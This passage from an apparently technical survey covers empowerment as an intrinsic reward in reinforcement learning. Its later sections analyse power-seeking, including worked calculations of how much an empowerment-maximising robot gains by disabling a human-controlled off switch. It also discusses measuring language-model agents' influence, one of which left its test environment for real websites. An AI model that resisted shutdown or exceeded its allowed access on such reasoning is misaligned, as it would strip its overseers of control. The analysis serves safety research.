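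$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the agent started, so it can't favour one policy over another. (The potential must be bounded, and zero once a run has ended.)

A designer can use empowerment as the potential by setting $\Phi$ to $\beta$ times empowerment. The robot beside the charger then loses $0.37\beta$ at every step it stays, or $3.70\beta$ in total. If it goes to the charger, it loses $3.70\beta$ at once. Going to the charger is better by exactly 1, however large $\beta$ is.

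A plain empowerment bonus is potential-based only if every state has the same empowerment, in which case it gives no guidance. To match the bonus for staying in a cell with empowerment $\mathfrak{E}(s)$, the potential there would have to be $-\beta\mathfrak{E}(s)/(1-\gamma)$. With these potentials, the formula gives the right bonus for a move from $s$ to $s'$ only if $\mathfrak{E}(s)=\mathfrak{E}(s')$.

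Ng and colleagues also proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the world. A bonus with $\beta=0.01$ would be safe for the robot beside the charger, but to establish this the designer needs to know the charger's value, its distance and the discount factor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

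Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Empowerment used as the potential is therefore an initial guess about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects it. A designer who wants the agent to keep valuing control for its own sake has to give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the task unchanged.

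### One equation for reward and influence

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, accept that change and ask whether the combined problem has a well-defined solution. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state as the best available immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Theirs is

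$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi,\,q}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha R(s,a)+\beta\log_2\frac{q(a\mid s',s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}+\gamma V^*(s')\right].$$

The middle term is new. A model $q$ infers the agent's action from the states before and after it. When this inference is as good as possible, the average logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the next state, which is effective empowerment over one step. Setting $\beta=0$ recovers ordinary reward maximisation, and setting $\alpha=0$ leaves only influence.

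In this equation, the best guess $q$ depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on $q$. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the equation still has exactly one solution for the values if rewards are bounded. Their algorithm finds it by running a version of Blahut–Arimoto inside each round of ordinary value updates, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

Even when the solution is unique, the agent can do its task less well than it could. Suppose a robot comes to a fork where the left path earns 1, the right path earns nothing, and each path reliably leads to a different room. If the robot always goes left, its choice conveys no information. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the best policy goes left only two-thirds of the time, which gives an average reward of 0.67 and 0.92 bits of influence. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes the robot go right only about once in a thousand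 times. Here the agent gives up some reward to vary its actions, whereas in the charger example the bonus made it give up the reward to stay somewhere.

These objectives form a family in which the information available to $q$ is one setting, and restricting that information gives other methods as special cases. If $q$ ignores the states and gives every action the same probability, the middle term becomes a bonus for random actions, up to a constant. This bonus rewards a robot even for pressing the clock's useless buttons, whereas the full $q$ gives no reward for doing so.

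Leibfried and colleagues tested two algorithms on simulated robots, with ten runs each. One followed the combined equation. The other first learned how much influence the robot could have in each state, then added this amount to the external reward, much like the bonus in the charger example. Both sped up early learning on three pendulum tasks. The first also helped a four-legged robot learn faster early on, and the second helped a hopping robot and a humanoid.

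Neither method consistently beat soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that uses the bonus for random actions, and adding the influence bonus to that algorithm didn't always help. Leibfried and colleagues note that a task may give its highest rewards in states with little empowerment, in which case the two signals conflict. They suggest changing the balance between the signals during training.

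### Rewarding progress instead of position

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend shaping theory to rewards that depend on what an agent has learned. They treat the agent's state as a pair $(s,h)$, where $s$ is its situation in the world and $h$ is its history, meaning everything it has observed so far. (The name stands for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.) The value of such a pair to an ideal learner splits into two parts:

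$$V^*(s,h)=\underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}}+\underbrace{V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}.$$

Here $h_0$ is the history before any learning. The value of opportunity is what the situation would be worth to a learner that had learned nothing, and the value of information is what the actual learner's knowledge adds to that. A robot gains opportunity when it moves closer to a charger it can see. It gains information when it searches an empty corridor for a hidden charger, because it then has fewer places left to look. Watching a random screen gives it neither opportunity nor information.

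On this view, intrinsic rewards are meant to signal one or both kinds of value, and they mislead an agent when they do so poorly. Lidayan and colleagues list information gain, prediction error and skill discovery as signals of information. They say empowerment also signals information, and that it steers an agent away from states it would otherwise overvalue. The second role makes sense for traps, but the link to information is doubtful once an agent knows its world, because it still has empowerment but has nothing left to learn.

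They then let the potential depend on the history, so the added reward is $\gamma\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t)$, and prove two results. The first is that, in systems that train a learning algorithm instead of a single policy, rewards of this form never change which algorithm is best, while any other form can change it in some environments.

In their test, an agent had ten pulls on two levers, one of which paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. When the agent received a direct bonus for pulling whichever lever had paid out first, it stuck with the bad lever whenever that one happened to pay out first. Using the count of those pulls as a potential instead sped up training, and the agent still learned the best strategy.

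The second result covers ordinary reinforcement learning. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, it eventually almost stops rising, so no policy can gain much by raising it further. After enough training, the best policy for the combined reward is arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far, which led the agent to try more levers before settling on the rewarded one. An agent given a bonus for the variety of its last ten pulls kept switching between the rewarded lever and others.

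The same difference appeared in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A bonus for distance from the bottom taught the car to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the run and the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential preserved the task but didn't speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. Using a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far helped the car reach the goal sooner, and the car kept reaching it.

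The second proof assumes that all runs have the same length. Once the potential settles at a constant $c$, each further step reduces the agent's reward by $(1-\gamma)c$, so the agent could keep more reward by ending the run early, even by falling into a pit. Lidayan and colleagues fix this by adding all the remaining shaping rewards when a run ends.

Empowerment could serve as a potential of this kind if the designer used the highest empowerment the agent has reached so far. This maximum never falls, and in a finite world it is bounded. The agent would earn a reward for reaching a state with higher empowerment than any before it, but nothing extra for staying there.

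### A guarantee for tasks not yet known

Salge and colleagues' hypothesis that empowerment helps with many goals was hard to test because it didn't specify the goals. Ji and colleagues specify them and prove a version of the hypothesis for worlds with a finite number of states. They make three assumptions:

1. The agent begins in a state $s_0$ with a set of skills it has already learned.
2. The reward in each state is an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. In the simplest version its variance equals the number of states, so that dividing a room in two on the map doesn't change how much returns vary.
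3. The agent finds out the rewards and uses whichever of its skills has the highest expected reward, without further training.

Let $J(s_0)$ be the reward that the agent earns on average over all such tasks. With mutual information in natural units,

$$J(s_0)\;\ge\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx0.80.$$

Each bit of effective empowerment therefore guarantees an average reward of about 0.34. An agent with no choice would average zero, because the rewards are as likely to be negative as positive.

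The proof compares one skill with the average of all the skills. An agent that can pick the better of the two gains more when they lead to very different states. The mutual information can be large only if some skills differ a lot from the average.

For example, a robot that can reliably choose between two rooms has 1 bit of empowerment if we count only which room it ends up in. It earns 0.80 on average, while the bound guarantees 0.34. With ten rooms, it earns 4.87 and the bound guarantees 1.14. Ji and colleagues likewise find that the bound gets looser as the number of skills grows and tighter as control becomes more reliable.

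The guarantee is about the skills the agent has. A robot at the most empowered point in a building gains nothing from being there if all its skills do the same thing.

### Where more control doesn't help

A minimum for each state doesn't rank the states. Ji and colleagues show this with two starting points. From one, the agent can reliably choose between two rooms. From the other, it can aim for any of three rooms, but it reaches the one it wants only 77 per cent of the time and each of the others 12 per cent of the time. Their transition probabilities and reward distribution give these values:

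| Starting point | Empowerment (bits) | Average reward with the best skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, reliable choice | 1 | 0.80 |
| Three rooms, unreliable choice | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The start with less empowerment is better preparation here, but only because the variance rule makes rewards vary more with three rooms than with two. If the variance were 1 in both cases, the start with two reliable rooms would be slightly better, at 0.56 versus 0.55.

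The general point still holds, however. Suppose the agent can aim for any of ten rooms and reaches the right one 46 per cent of the time and each of the others 6 per cent of the time. Its empowerment is only 0.61 bits, but it averages 0.62 on these tasks, still more than it does with the two reliable rooms. Empowerment penalises unreliable control more heavily than the tasks do.

In continuous worlds the guarantee can fail almost completely. Suppose a robot can move its hand to any of 1,024 points, all within a centimetre of the same spot, and its sensors can distinguish them. With a discount factor of 0.9, it has 9 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the best and worst points differ by at most 0.018 in discounted reward. Adding more distinguishable points inside the same centimetre raises empowerment without limit but does not change this bound. Skill learners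 that distinguish skills by tiny changes in elbow angle have the same problem, and Ji and colleagues' proof shows that it can affect potential empowerment too.

The guarantee also fails if tasks reward things the agent can't control. Suppose a robot can reliably choose among many rooms, but each task gives the same reward in all of them. Even if that reward varies greatly between tasks, choosing a room never helps, no matter how many bits the choice conveys.

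When rewards vary more in some directions than in others, Ji and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which is the original bound multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards in the direction where they vary least. If the rewards don't vary at all in some direction, this bound is zero.

An agent that maximises empowerment could therefore choose a poor place to wait. It would choose a switchboard that selects one of four worthless images, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment, over a switch that controls the charger, which gives it 1 bit. Ji and colleagues describe their results as a partial answer to the hypothesis. The theorem is useful to a designer if nearly everything the agent can influence might matter, but it guarantees very little in a building full of decorative switches.

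### What a set of skills covers

An earlier result from Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) concerns a different way of adapting. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the agent can change its whole distribution over future states instead of choosing one of its learned skills, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, summarise the result as showing that skill learning produces a good starting point for later training, although the skills may not cover every useful behaviour.

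Potential empowerment can be pictured as the radius of a ball whose centre is the average of an optimal set of skills. Starting from this centre keeps the worst-case distance to any new behaviour as small as possible. The skills themselves lie on the edge of the ball, so they may not include a useful behaviour that lies inside it.

Suppose a robot has four possible behaviours. The first three each favour a different room, A, B or C, reaching that room 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. The fourth reaches A or B equally often, and never C. The greatest possible mutual information between behaviour and room is 0.66 bits, which the robot achieves by using the first three behaviours equally often. An optimal skill learner leaves out the fourth because its KL divergence from the resulting average distribution over rooms is only 0.58 bits. If the next task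 is to avoid C, the fourth behaviour is the best one, since every learned skill reaches C at least 10 per cent of the time.

### Each kind of goal needs its own skills

Many later tasks consist of reaching a particular state. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that researchers mean at least three different things by "reaching a state", and that each corresponds to a different skill reward.

| Kind of goal | When the agent earns a reward | What should reveal the skill |
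|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | on every visit, with later visits discounted | the state at a random stopping time |
| Exact timing | only if it is there at step $K$ | the state at step $K$ |
| Opportunity window | on its first arrival, if that is by step $K$ | how soon it first reached each state |

These goals can require different behaviour in the same place. In Modirshanechi and colleagues' example, an agent can try to jump across a river, which is quick but usually fails, or take a slower bridge. With simpler numbers, suppose a jump gets a robot across in one step half the time and otherwise the river sweeps it away, while the bridge always takes three steps. If the robot has to be across at step three, it should take the bridge. If any arrival within three steps counts but each step after the first halves the reward, the jump is worth 0.5 and the bridge 0.25.

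Modirshanechi and colleagues connect goals with skills through goal sensitivity, which measures how much better an agent does at a goal when it aims for that goal than when it aims for one picked at random. For persistent and exactly timed goals, goal sensitivity equals average performance minus a constant. They also prove upper and lower bounds that link goal sensitivity to the mutual information between the goal and the outcome.

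For example, suppose there are four equally likely goals and the agent's goal conveys 1 bit about where it will be at step $K$. Its average success rate must then lie between 50 and 81 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an agent that ignores its goal. The low end describes an agent that reaches two of the rooms perfectly and the other two never. The high end describes an agent that is fairly good at all four and whose mistakes are spread evenly. (The lower limit assumes that aiming for a goal never makes the agent worse at reaching it than aiming for another.)

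A mismatched skill reward does not guarantee this. Skills that take different routes to the same room are perfectly distinguishable from their whole trajectories, but they are useless to an agent that needs skills that put it in different rooms at step $K$.

The benefit of learning more skills also depends on how evenly later goals use them. If nearly every goal requires the same two skills out of thirty, learning the other twenty-eight doesn't help much. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore suggest checking both the number of distinct skills and how evenly the goals use them.

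For goals with an opportunity window, the general bound holds in only one direction, and which skill reward is best remains an open question. The distinction between these goals and persistent ones matters less in deterministic environments, where the shortest path is the best way to reach either kind. In general, though, a designer has to know what form the later goals will take before choosing a skill reward.

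### Practice before the task

Training an agent on empowerment first and the task second avoids some of the conflict between them, because the agent no longer receives the intrinsic reward when it starts on the task. Schneider and colleagues tested this in grid worlds by first training an agent to move to states with high empowerment, then giving it the task of reaching a particular cell.

The method adds up empowerment over many horizons instead of choosing one, multiplying the weight by 0.95 for each extra step. This avoids the flat scores of very long horizons, such as the nearly uniform map at 32 steps. Later learning suffered when the horizon was too long and benefited less when it was too short.

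How much empowerment practice helped depended on the learning algorithm. For simple policy-gradient and actor-critic methods, Schneider and colleagues ran 835 trials per algorithm, covering every goal cell. Agents that had practised with empowerment learned faster with both methods, but the advantage was smaller for the actor-critic. With PPO, a stronger actor-critic method, practice made no clear difference. With DQN, which learns the value of each action, practice improved learning speed and final performance by a fairly small amount. Schneider and colleagues suspect that practice reduces random variation in learning, which the stronger algorithms already control by other means.

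The experiments also compared two kinds of practice. One agent learned to go to states with high empowerment, and the other learned the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity in each state. Both helped the simple policy-gradient method, but going to empowered states helped more. The only baseline was an untrained agent, so the results don't show that empowerment is better than practising with curiosity or with randomly chosen goals. The grids were small enough to calculate empowerment directly from the known rules.

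*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from recordings of earlier behaviour. The method learns 50 skills and a model of where each would lead, without running any of them in the world. It also adds a little noise to the actions, because otherwise two skills could count as completely different even if their paths were almost identical. Ji and colleagues identified this problem in continuous worlds.

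Garg and colleagues then use the estimates to guide exploration in goal-reaching tasks. They warn that a plain bonus could keep the agent from leaving highly empowered states. They therefore base the bonus on the highest empowerment the agent reaches during a run, so it can leave those states without penalty. They also reduce the bonus's weight to zero by halfway through training, which worked better than keeping it constant.

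The bonus improved on a standard goal-reaching method in five of nine combinations of task and recorded data, with five runs per combination, and made little difference in the other four. It also helped on several tasks when combined with a reward for novelty.

In one task, a four-legged robot has to push a ball to a goal. As expected, the estimated empowerment was highest when the robot was next to the ball and dropped as soon as it kicked the ball away. But the bonus brought no clear improvement over the standard method with either set of recordings, so a plausible estimate of empowerment was not enough to make the robot learn faster.

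## When keeping options open becomes seeking power

An agent that maximises empowerment balances a pendulum, or stands in the middle of a grid, because those states give it the most options. In a world with tools, energy supplies and an off switch that people control, the same objective could lead it to collect the tools, guard the supplies and disable the switch. Some researchers therefore see empowerment as a possible source of power-seeking in artificial agents.

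### The argument and its premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that maximises empowerment prefers states from which it can bring about more distinguishable futures.
2. Resources, survival and freedom from interference usually give an agent more such futures.
3. The agent therefore seeks resources, survival and freedom from interference for their own sake, whatever task its designer gives it.

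The first premise follows from the definition of empowerment, as long as the agent can estimate its empowerment reasonably well. It doesn't hold for an agent that earns a skill reward, such as the robot that gave up all its options by jumping into a pit.

The second premise is a claim about the world. Its safest part is survival, since a dead agent has 0 bits of empowerment. Resources matter only if they let the agent produce outcomes its sensors can tell apart, so a spare charger identical to the first may add nothing. The gain also depends on whether a resource adds outcomes or multiplies them. A robot with 64 possible outcomes gains 1 bit from 64 more, while a robot with a million gains about 0.0001 bits. But independent control over one more lamp doubles the number of combinations and adds 1 bit in both cases, so a robot that keeps finding new things to control has no natural stopping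 point.

Freedom from interference is the least certain part of the argument, because people can raise a robot's empowerment as well as lower it. A person who moves the robot's things at random adds noise and lowers its empowerment, while one who fetches whichever of four objects the robot asks for gives it 2 bits. An empowerment maximiser would favour removing the first person and keeping the second, so it may seek control over people as well as freedom from them.

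The premises don't fully support the words "whatever task" in the conclusion. If empowerment is a bonus added to an external reward, its weight and form determine whether it can override the task. The argument is strongest for an agent that has no other reward, or whose bonus is large and permanent.

### A switch that the agent does not control

Suppose a robot can reliably bring about any of 64 outcomes, so its empowerment is 6 bits. Someone then installs a switch that ends the run with probability 0.1, whatever the robot does. Nine times in ten the final state still reveals which outcome the robot chose, and one time in ten it reveals nothing. The capacity is

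$$0.9\times\log_2 64=5.4\ \text{bits}.$$

Disabling the switch therefore increases the robot's empowerment by 0.6 bits. Since $2^{5.4}\approx 42$, the switch reduces empowerment about as much as losing 22 of the robot's 64 outcomes would. The robot has this incentive to disable the switch even if it isn't programmed to value its own survival and has no task that a shutdown would interrupt.

The robot's incentive to disable the switch depends on who controls it and when they use it. If only the robot can turn itself off, being off is a 65th outcome, and its empowerment rises slightly to 6.02 bits. If people turn it off only when it brings about one forbidden outcome, "off" replaces that outcome. The robot still has 64 distinguishable outcomes and 6 bits, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch. If people forbid half of the outcomes, the robot has 32 permitted outcomes plus "off", which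 is 5.04 bits, and it gains almost one bit by disabling the switch.

A short horizon protects people only if the agent's planning is short-sighted too. A shutdown beyond the horizon doesn't affect the current score, but an empowerment maximiser adds up its scores over time, and this sum can cover a much longer period than each score does. Suppose each score has a one-step horizon, the robot discounts later scores by 0.99 per step, and a shutdown is certain after 50 steps. The robot expects 6 bits at each of those steps and nothing afterwards, a discounted total of about 237 bits. If it disabled the switch, it could expect 600 bits.

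### Two measures of power

Empowerment counts what an agent could bring about without asking whether any of it is worth having. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead. They define the POWER of a state as the average value an agent could obtain from it over many possible reward functions $R$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

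$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the expected discounted reward under the best policy for $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent receives that reward whatever it does, and the fraction in front turns the discounted sum into an average per step.

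For example, suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot can reach any of $n$ states in one step and stay there. It would choose the best one, whose expected reward is $n/(n+1)$. The table assumes that being switched off also has a random reward, which averages 0.5.

| What the robot can reach | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 0 | 0.500 |
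| 2 places | 1 | 0.667 |
| 15 places | 3.91 | 0.938 |
| 64 places, with a 10 per cent chance of shutdown | 5.4 | 0.936 |
| 64 places | 6 | 0.985 |
| 128 places | 7 | 0.992 |

Disabling the switch raises both measures, but POWER would still rise if the robot kept only 15 of its 64 places, whereas empowerment would rise only if it kept at least 43. The threshold for POWER is lower because, for most goals, the best of 15 places is nearly as good as the best of 64, while a shutdown takes away almost half of what the robot could have had.

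*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) explains when such measures must agree. One state gives an agent at least as much power as another if the agent can produce every pattern of future states and actions from the first that it can from the second. The first state is then at least as good for every possible goal, and any measure that grows with the set of possible futures ranks it at least as high. When neither set contains the other, the measures can disagree, as they do about 15 safe places and 64 risky ones. A robot loses nothing by disabling the switch if it can still turn itself off, but if it could no longer be off at all, it would be worse placed for the goal of being off.

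Turner and colleagues consider POWER the better measure of control. One of their objections to empowerment is that it needs an arbitrary horizon, which Ji and colleagues' random stopping time largely answers. Another objection still applies. In a simplified version of their example, a robot enters a red or a blue room and then ends up in one of two final rooms. In one building the first choice determines the final room, while in the other the robot can choose again. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether it is measured after one step or two. A random stopping time doesn't change this, because empowerment still depends on where the robot is at only one moment. POWER is higher in the second building, since the robot can pick the better first room and the better final room separately.

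### Power as a means and as an end

Turner and colleagues describe agents that seek power as a means to earning reward, whereas an empowerment maximiser seeks power as an end. A robot rewarded for reaching a locked charger has a reason to find the key, but no use for it after reaching the charger. An empowerment maximiser would keep the key and look for others.

Turner and colleagues count reward functions to prove that instrumental power-seeking is common. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options behind another action, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second. Suppose a robot can end up switched off or in any of 64 other states, and all 65 have different rewards. Being off has the highest reward in only one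 of every 65 reassignments, so a robot that cares only about its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown in the other 64.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can observe which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, although most trained agents do not.
- The world has symmetries, so that one set of options contains a copy of another.
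- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximises its long-run average reward. An agent that cared only about the next step might not mind a shutdown.

"Most" also refers to a count of rewards, not the probability that designers will choose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions and that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

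An optimal agent also doesn't always seek POWER. In one of their examples, one route leads to three possible final states and has a POWER of 3/4. Another leads more directly to two of those states and has a POWER of 2/3. The second route is still optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions, because the best state is usually one of those two. An empowerment maximiser would tend to take the first route whatever the reward function, which makes its behaviour easier to predict.

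### From useful to pursued

Philosophers have questioned whether an agent will seek power merely because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first doesn't imply the second, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim needs an even stronger argument, and Thorstad thinks neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments supply one.

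Building power into the objective closes the first gap, which usefulness alone cannot do. An empowerment maximiser pursues control because its designer rewards it for doing so. The gap between pursuing power and pursuing it to a catastrophic degree remains. A robot whose sensors distinguish 64 outcomes can have at most 6 bits of empowerment, and once it can produce all 64 reliably, further resources add nothing. A robot with detailed sensors and a long horizon has much more to gain.

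Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, and proves versions of it for agents that maximise expected utility in a decision tree. Tarsney also proves that no such general goal can rank all of an agent's options, so someone who doesn't know the agent's final goals often can't predict which option it will take. Predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because if an agent can bring about almost anything, its options include almost every option other agents have.

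This limitation affects empowerment differently, because empowerment gives every state a number, and so ranks them all, once a designer fixes the sensors, the horizon and the available behaviours. Those are the choices that Tarsney leaves open. We can use the ranking to predict what an empowerment maximiser would prefer, but not what an agent with some other goal would.

### An agent that gathers, builds and survives

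Until recently, experiments with empowerment maximisers mostly used worlds too simple for resources to matter much. In Ji and colleagues' grid, for example, the key was the only tool. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained an empowerment maximiser in Crafter, a game where an agent can collect materials, make tools, eat, sleep and fight. They used a fast version with 17 actions and 22 achievements, and didn't reward the agent for any achievement.

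Their algorithm, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains one policy to reach empowered states and another to carry out skills:

1. The first policy acts for 100 steps.
2. The agent draws a skill at random, and the skill policy carries it out for up to 900 more steps.
3. A classifier learns to identify the skill from the state where it began and a state that it later reached.
4. The skill policy learns to make its skills easier to identify, and also learns to predict how identifiable they will be from any given starting state.
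5. The average of these predictions over eight random skills becomes the estimate of the state's empowerment, which is the reward for the first policy.

The estimate counts only skills the agent has learned, which is arguably an advantage. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the person has the power to win. They propose a version of POWER that depends on the policies an agent can actually find, and SEE does something similar for empowerment.

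After a billion steps of training, the agent consistently unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per run. The best earlier agent with an intrinsic reward unlocked about 5.5 after the same amount of training. The comparison favours SEE somewhat, because it also ran nearly one extra simulated step for each counted step to train its classifier. The achievement count covers the whole run, so some achievements come from the skills rather than the search for empowered states.

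The agent's behaviour resembled what the second premise of the power-seeking argument describes. Its estimated empowerment rose as it gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and made tools. Early in training it learned to build a shelter of plants and tables when enemies appeared. It also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. An agent that Ji and colleagues rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

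The gathering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the only outcomes counted were 12 features of the agent's inventory, which gave the agent an obvious reason to collect things. Survival is better evidence, because health was not among the outcomes. The agent presumably protected itself because it could not change its inventory after it died.

Two experiments placed a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball and used the same objective, except for which variables counted as outcomes. When all 42 position and joint variables counted, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When only the ball's position counted, it walked to the ball. Whether the robot tried to control the ball therefore depended on which outcomes the designer chose.

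Ji and colleagues describe the first policy as accumulating power and the skills as spending it. From beside the ball, the robot used the skills to kick it in different directions, which left the robot with less control over it. Skill rewards alone are therefore a poor model of an agent that accumulates power, although they can supply the abilities that make a position powerful. In SEE the accumulation lasts only 100 steps before a skill takes over, and the estimate in Crafter covers about the next 20 steps on average. Nobody in the game can switch the agent off, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would resist being switched off.

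Part of SEE's success also comes from a change to the reward. For the first 30 per cent of training, Ji and colleagues leave out the term that discourages exploration, as CSF does, and then add it back gradually. The agent unlocked the most achievements, more than nine, when they left the term out throughout, but its estimates were then no longer lower bounds on empowerment. When they included the term throughout, the agent unlocked far fewer.

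### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the much broader claim that an ideal agent seeks power intrinsically even when its designer rewards only an external task. Their ideal agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of a perfect reinforcement learner, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, weighs each one by its prior probability and the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

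Their argument uses Self-AIXI, a version that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Instead of searching through all possible futures, it learns to predict its own actions. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy and $\zeta$ the agent's prediction of what it will do. Hayashi and Takahashi write variational empowerment, a lower bound on empowerment, as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}}=\mathcal{I}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big],$$

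where $\mathcal{I}$ is empowerment and $i$ runs over the steps up to the horizon. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the KL divergence falls to zero. Variational empowerment then rises to $\mathcal{I}$, and they conclude that the agent has maximised empowerment.

The formula shows that the lower bound becomes tight. The divergence is the gap between the bound and $\mathcal{I}$, so closing it makes the bound equal to $\mathcal{I}$ without increasing $\mathcal{I}$. Suppose one room has a charger with two buttons, one of which draws power and earns a reward of 1 per step. The robot sees the same image whichever button it presses, so its empowerment over the image is 0 bits. Another room has the switchboard, which offers 2 bits of empowerment but no reward. The optimal policy stays at the charger. If the robot gives the power button a probability of one half when predicting its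 own action, its one-step variational empowerment is $0-1=-1$ bit. Once it predicts its action perfectly, the gap closes and the figure rises to 0, which is still below the 2 bits available at the switchboard.

The divergence may not even reach zero. The earlier result is that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches the optimum. If two actions are equally good, the agent can earn the optimal reward by always taking one while $\pi^*$ takes the other, and the divergence between the two policies is then infinite.

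Another problem is that Hayashi and Takahashi define the outcome as a history that includes the agent's own actions. The mutual information between actions and a history that contains them equals the entropy of the actions. With four buttons, its maximum is 2 bits everywhere, including at the clock, where the buttons do nothing, so an agent could not use it to tell a powerful position from a helpless one.

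Hayashi and Takahashi's informal example is more convincing. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent that considers only that reward may be indifferent between them, while an agent that values empowerment prefers the region with more control. But the example assumes that the agent values empowerment, which is what the paper claimed about AIXI and needed to show. AIXI looks beyond short-term reward and would choose the region with more control if it expected control to bring more reward later, which is ordinary instrumental power-seeking. The paper is right that power-seeking can have two sources, but it doesn't show that an agent with only an external reward has both.

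### Measuring influence in language-model agents

Developers generally don't train language-model agents to maximise empowerment, but it may still be possible to measure the agents' influence. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method for doing this. EELMA records an agent's text observations and actions, then trains a model to score how well an observation predicts a later one, with and without the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores estimates the agent's effective empowerment, defined here as the mutual information between its action and a later state.

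Because the method compares the meaning of texts, it can treat two descriptions of the same situation as one state. In grid and puzzle games where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Stopping the agents from reasoning in writing before acting cut their empowerment in the grid game from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

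Song and colleagues then removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them before starting its assigned work. An agent that used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and remembered its previous step logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information is never negative, so the minus sign reflects estimation error. The method could be useful for monitoring because, without any built-in rule about passwords, it identified the moment the agent gained access.

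However, a gain in access isn't evidence of a motive, because the agent needed to log in to do its job. A perfectly obedient agent would have scored just as highly. Song and colleagues state that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking. They mainly propose empowerment as a measure of capability, and in three of four kinds of web task it rose with the reward the agents earned.

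One exception was an agent using the model Qwen2.5-32B on a copy of Reddit. It did badly but had fairly high empowerment, because in 43 of 106 runs it left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues attribute its leaving to confusion. The score was misleading as a measure of capability, but someone monitoring agents for unauthorised access might want this behaviour to raise an alarm. Another exception was a set of customer-service tasks that almost every model failed. The smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which the method counted as influence although the agents had achieved nothing.

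Effective empowerment would also miss some of the behaviour that the power-seeking argument predicts. An agent that collected passwords and then waited might score high when it logged in with each one but low afterwards, because it would not be using its access. Detecting it would require estimating its potential empowerment, which is harder because the options it holds in reserve don't appear in its recorded actions.

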